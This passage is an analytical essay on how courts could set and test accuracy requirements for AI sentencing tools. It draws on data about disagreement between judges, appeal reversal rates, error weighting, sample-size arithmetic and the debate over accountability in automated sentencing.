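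Working judges also rule differently on similar cases. In Harris County, Texas, magistrates decide whether people charged with the more serious misdemeanours must post cash bail to be released before trial. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, matched similar cases in the records of 21 magistrates. A magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be justified, because cases that look alike in the records can differ in details that only the magistrate heard.

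The best figures on how much prison terms differ between judges come from US federal courts. These courts generally assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should have similar caseloads over several years. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the highest median sentence of any judge was at least 16 months longer than the lowest. Medians ranged from zero to 64 months among Philadelphia's 23 judges and from 10 to 30 months among San Diego's 16. Seven courthouses had no difference. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found that the average spread between judges in 30 cities rose from 18.2 to 27.6 on its scale in the 13 years after the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory.

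Comparing whole courts can miss most of the disparity in sentence length. Brunton-Smith, Sferopoulos and colleagues analysed 7,212 violent and sexual offences in England and Wales and found that most of this disparity arose between judges, not between courts.

The Chinese studies mostly compare places. For *Equality before the Law* (2021), researchers trained models on past judgments from seven regions and measured how far the models' sentences for the same cases differed. For traffic offences, their index of inconsistency was 0.553 between regions and 0.127 within a region. *Sentencing equilibrium in rape cases*, however, reports negligible differences across China in the sentences of 15,142 offenders. The results may differ because the studies cover different offences, and neither study measures how much judges in the same court differ.

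Raw agreement, the share of cases decided the same way, can make judges or software look more consistent than they are. According to *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), US immigration judges granted 55.8% of asylum claims in New York City and 8.8% in West Los Angeles. Two judges who granted claims at random at these rates would agree in 51% of cases in New York (0.558² + 0.442²) and 84% in West Los Angeles. Anyone comparing a system with judges should subtract the agreement expected by chance.

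### How often higher courts change a decision

| Court and year | Cases | Share changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia (US) Court of Appeals, 2025 | 577 criminal appeals | 21% |
| Taiwan's Supreme Court, 2024 | 5,527 criminal appeals | 7.1% sent back |
| Chinese courts, 2025 | 8,728 challenges by prosecutors | 46% |

The Georgia figure comes from the Georgia Court of Appeals' *2025 Direct Appeals by Disposition Method* and excludes 213 dismissed, transferred or withdrawn appeals. Of the rest, the court upheld 456, reversed 52 at least in part, vacated 48 and sent back 21. In Taiwan, the share sent back was between 7.1% and 14.4% in every year from 2015 to 2024, according to Judicial Yuan statistics.

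The Chinese figure comes from the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026 and covers both criminal and non-criminal cases. It is high because prosecutors choose which decisions to challenge. In the *AppellateGen* collection of ordinary Chinese appeals, higher courts changed only about one judgment in ten.

These percentages don't measure how often trial judges make mistakes. Many defendants with a good argument never appeal, and appeal courts often uphold a sentence if it is within the range a reasonable judge could choose. The lawful punishments picked by the Polish candidates might all have survived an appeal. So if a supreme court sends back 7% of appeals, that doesn't show that a system with a 7% error rate is as good as the courts.

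### Why agreement with past decisions has a ceiling

Most accuracy scores compare a system's answer with one judge's decision. If judges disagree, even a perfect system can't score 100%. In the Polish case, the most common choice was a suspended prison term, and a system that gave that answer would match a randomly chosen candidate only 54% of the time. Two randomly chosen candidates would pick the same type of punishment 39% of the time.

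The Texas figures give a rough estimate of how often a system could, at best, match a magistrate's decisions across a whole caseload. Suppose a magistrate gives the more likely of two answers with probability p. Two similar cases then get the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.76 gives p = 0.86, so a system that always gave the magistrate's more likely answer would match about 86% of the decisions. If some cases are clear and others are toss-ups, the maximum is lower, and can be as low as 76%.

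Better records would raise accuracy. Manchanda and colleagues had already set aside about 18% of all decisions because no simple rule could explain them. They read the paperwork for 100 of these, and every one involved a mistake on a form, a criminal record from elsewhere, or a detail of the case that the database left out.

A system can also get closer to the ceiling by learning each judge's habits. *The Judge Variable* used French child custody rulings to compare models trained on one judge's decisions with a model trained on many judges' decisions. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. A lawyer forecasting a result would want that gain, but a court would not, because a sentencing tool that gave each judge a different term for the same defendant would preserve the differences it was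 supposed to reduce.

Agreement also does not make an answer right, and the 54% of Polish candidates who chose a suspended term could have been wrong about the law. A better reference would come from a panel of, say, five judges who sentence the same 300 files independently. Researchers could then test whether a system is at least as consistent as judges by comparing how far each judge's term is from the median of the other four with how far the system's term is from those same medians. The panel could still share a mistake, so someone would have to check separately that each median term was lawful.

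### From a use to a requirement

The same system can be good enough for one task and dangerous in another, so a court needs to build its requirement around the task:

1. Name the use, including who sees the output and when.
2. List the errors that the output could cause.
3. Decide how bad each error is compared with the others.
4. Set the highest rate of each error that the court will tolerate.
5. Test the system on cases like those it will meet.

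Courts are likely to skip weighing false convictions against false acquittals, because it requires a moral choice. But a system has these weights built in even if no one chose them. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting does less expected harm than acquitting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. A program tuned for the highest accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and gives a guilty verdict whenever that probability is above 50%.

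The best prediction of a prison term also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a case could reasonably lead to 24, 30, 36, 42 or 48 months, all equally likely. If each month too long is as bad as each month too short, the best single prediction is 36. If each month too long is twice as bad, the best prediction is 30. Some people would reject the two-to-one weight, since a term that is too short can wrong the victim and is unfair to others who served the full term. The legislature or the courts should choose the weight after hearing from prosecutors and defence lawyers, rather than let a software company set it through its choice of training formula.

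### Example: flagging unusual sentences

Suppose a court passes 10,000 sentences a year, and 200 of the draft sentences are seriously wrong. A program compares each draft with past cases and sends the unusual ones to a second judge, who has time to read 500.

If the program misses an error, the defendant is no worse off than without it, as long as the first judge stays just as careful. A false alarm adds about an hour of reading. The court decides that missing a wrong sentence is as bad as 20 unnecessary readings, so it wants to flag any draft with more than about a 5% chance (1/21) of being wrong. It also requires the program to catch at least 70% of the wrong sentences, which is 140. That leaves room for 360 false alarms among the 9,800 sound drafts, or 3.7%.

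At this standard, 28% of the alarms would be correct, whereas 2% of files picked at random would warrant one. Qwen3-Max would not meet it at the rates estimated from its results on artificially altered judgments. It would raise 588 or 1,372 false alarms, depending on which class of judgment was larger in that test.

The court could test whether its program catches at least 70% of wrong sentences by running it on 200 sentences that an appeal court or a panel had found to be wrong. The program would have to catch at least 152 of them to show this with 95% confidence, because a program with a true rate of 70% could catch 145 or 150 by luck. The court's program would also have to raise no more than 26 false alarms among 1,000 sound sentences.

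Even a program that passes its reliability test will only find sentences that differ from the usual ones. If most judges in a region punish theft too harshly, it will flag the more lenient sentences. The court should therefore count flags for unusually long and unusually short sentences separately, and check whether flagged sentences are moving towards the average.

### Example: recommending a prison term

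A recommended sentence needs a stricter standard because the judge sees it before deciding and can be drawn towards it. The table gives an illustrative set of limits, measured against the median sentence from a panel of judges.

| Error in the recommended term | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|
| Outside the statutory range with no legal ground | Below 0.1% |
| Immediate prison where the panel would suspend the term | Below 1% |
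| Too long by more than a quarter and more than three months | Below 2% |
| Too short by the same margin | Below 4% |

In Deng's timber fraud case, the court imposed 36 months. A recommendation of 18 months would break two of these limits because it would be unlawful and far too short. A recommendation of 48 months would be lawful but too long.

The limit for unlawful terms is the lowest because these errors are the easiest to prevent. Once the judge has decided how serious the offence is, an ordinary program can check whether the term falls within the legal range. The limits for terms that are too long or too short reflect the view that an excess month is twice as bad as a missing one.

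Published results are far from meeting these limits. In the Taiwanese test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted prison terms that were off by more than three months in about half the cases. Newer models may do better, but a court would have to test them to find out.

Judges might also exceed the 2% limit on large errors. If individual members of the panel miss the others' median by more than a quarter in 15% of cases, the median is too uncertain to justify holding a system to that limit. The court could then require the system to make fewer large errors than the judges do, and have it show a range of months instead of a single number. The limit on unlawful terms should stay the same, because judges' disagreement about the right term doesn't justify an unlawful one.

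Because judges can also use a good recommendation badly, the final test should compare the sentences they give with and without the system.

### How many cases it takes to prove a low error rate

If a system makes no unlawful recommendations in about 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of such recommendations is below 0.1%. This is because a system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a 0.999ⁿ chance of making none in n cases, and that chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a test of n cases with no errors shows with the same confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n, so 300 cases without an error only show that it is below 1%.

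One error in the test raises the number of cases needed to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. A system also has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

The calculation is valid only if the test cases resemble the court's future cases and nobody changes the system afterwards. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the system needs a new test. Someone must also know the right answer in every test case, so for the statutory range a lawyer has to check 3,000 files.

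### Why an overall rate is not enough

A system can have a low overall error rate but a high error rate for a rare charge. According to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026), Chinese courts received 727,300 first-instance criminal cases in the first nine months of 2026. Of these, 13,069 concerned drug trafficking and production, and 791 concerned the production or sale of unsafe food. The table shows what we could conclude about each charge if a system handled a random sample of 3,000 cases with this mix without error.

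| Charge | Cases in the sample | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All charges | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Drug trafficking and production | 54 | 5.4% |
| Unsafe food | 3 | 63% |

A system could be wrong in more than half of food cases and still have a fair chance of passing. Its record in drunk-driving cases does not help a food seller who faces prison.

Testing each charge separately is easy for common offences such as dangerous driving, since Chinese courts closed 232,000 of those cases in 2025. But at the 2026 rate, the whole country would take nearly three years to produce 3,000 food cases, and the law might change in the meantime. A court could accept a higher limit for rare charges, have lawyers write realistic extra cases, or switch the system off for those charges. Switching it off is the safest choice, because the judge loses little by deciding a few unusual cases without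 it.

A court that tests the system on 20 charges and uses it only for those that pass also has to allow for luck. If the true error rate were 0.1% for all 20, about one would probably pass by chance. Requiring roughly 6,000 error-free cases per charge instead of 3,000 would keep the risk of any charge passing by chance at about 5%.

The same reasoning applies to groups of defendants, such as women, migrants or people without a lawyer. Dividing cases by both group and charge soon leaves categories with almost no cases. Substitution tests are a more practical way to check for differences in treatment, since they reuse the same files. They can show that a system treats two groups alike, but not that it is accurate for either.

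### From a rate to people

Chinese courts sentenced 955,700 people under final judgments in those nine months, which is about 1.27 million a year. If courts used one system for all of them and followed its recommendations, each error rate would affect this many people:

| Error rate | People a year in China | In a court that sentences 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,270 | 2 |
| 1% | 12,700 | 20 |
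| 2% | 25,500 | 40 |

If judges caught 60% of the errors, the numbers would fall by 60%. In 2025, Chinese courts acquitted 294 people and cleared 39 on retrial who had been wrongly convicted. A system that caused wrongful convictions at a rate of 0.1% would add more than 30 times as many a year as retrials now correct, though the number of people cleared does not show how many innocent people courts convict.

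A local court might see two errors a year and reasonably attribute them to chance. Only someone who collected errors from every court would notice that they all came from the same fault.

### Whether any accuracy is enough

People disagree about whether a court could let a system decide sentences, even if it met all these requirements and clearly outperformed judges. Those in favour argue that a defendant has a right to a correct sentence, and to the same sentence as others in the same position. They say that judges often violate both rights, that a well-tested system would do so less often, and that a court should choose the method that wrongs fewer people.

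Posner and Saran began their experiments thinking that if language models performed like human judges, they might make cheap, accurate and tireless adjudicators, free of ideological bias and career worries. *The Judge Variable* finds a similar aim in much research on judgment prediction, and cites a 2023 survey by Wu Yifan that presents AI as a way to make judges more consistent. For bail, Manchanda and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and others (2018) in which simple models predicted missed court dates better than New York judges did, while reducing both detention and racial disparities.

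The claim that judges often fail depends on counting disagreement as failure. TRAC warns against assuming this, because judges need room to consider the whole case and no set of rules can replace that. *The Judge Variable* treats differences between judges as a normal part of judging, not a flaw to remove. These are fair points about the federal and French data, but they don't explain the Polish results. Every candidate there had the same offender and the same file, so nothing about the offender can account for the differences.

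The claim that a system would fail less often is harder to test for sentencing than for bail. A released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't, but no later event shows that 36 months was the right term, so a "more accurate" sentence can only mean one closer to what some group of people thinks is right. For example, Posner and Saran concluded that whether following precedent more closely made GPT-4o a better judge depends on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries.

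Most opponents reject the last step, that a court should choose the method with fewer errors. They think a court owes a defendant not only a correct result but also reasons that the defendant can challenge and a person who answers for the decision. This side includes Medvedeva and McBride, who oppose all such software for judges, and 陈 and 徐, who would never let its output be decisive. Manchanda and colleagues found that many magistrates already follow simple formulas, but they still hold that people must always be available to correct a decision. They cite Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) for the concern that algorithms are least suitable where a case calls for fairness and moral discretion.

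The demand for reasons favours human judges less than it first appears. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. They gave ordinary legal arguments, which language models can also write. Even incomplete reasons are useful, whether a judge or a model wrote them, because an appeal court can check whether they support the decision. A simple published formula might explain a sentence better than either, since the defendant could see exactly how many months each factor added. Manchanda and colleagues favour formulas of this kind over systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

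The demand for an accountable person is stronger. In one of the Texas cases, a defendant had missed a court date, and the data didn't include the reason. He told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. A program that was perfectly accurate on the recorded data would have got this wrong, because the data lacked his explanation. The decision needed a person who could listen to him, believe him and order his release.

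Even if a judge could hear objections after a program set the sentence, this would protect only defendants who knew what went wrong and had a lawyer to say so. Others would serve the wrong sentence. The judge would also see the program's term before thinking about the case, and that number could influence the decision.

Accountability can also come with too much inconsistency. American courts let juries decide guilt even though the verdict depends partly on luck. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) estimates that drawing a less favourable jury makes a Black defendant about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted. Anyone who still wants to keep juries must believe that judgment by fellow citizens is worth some inconsistency. The same person can reasonably prefer a human judge to a more consistent program, but should be able to say how much inconsistency is too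 much.

These objections have little force against the flagging program, because a judge still decides the sentence, gives reasons and answers for it. They apply fully to a program that sentences people by itself, and I think greater accuracy can't answer them, because even a program that made no errors would give the defendant no one to persuade. They apply partly to a program that recommends a prison term, and how far depends on what judges do with the recommendation. If judges adopted 98% of the recommendations after two minutes' reading, they would be formally accountable for sentences that the program had in effect decided.
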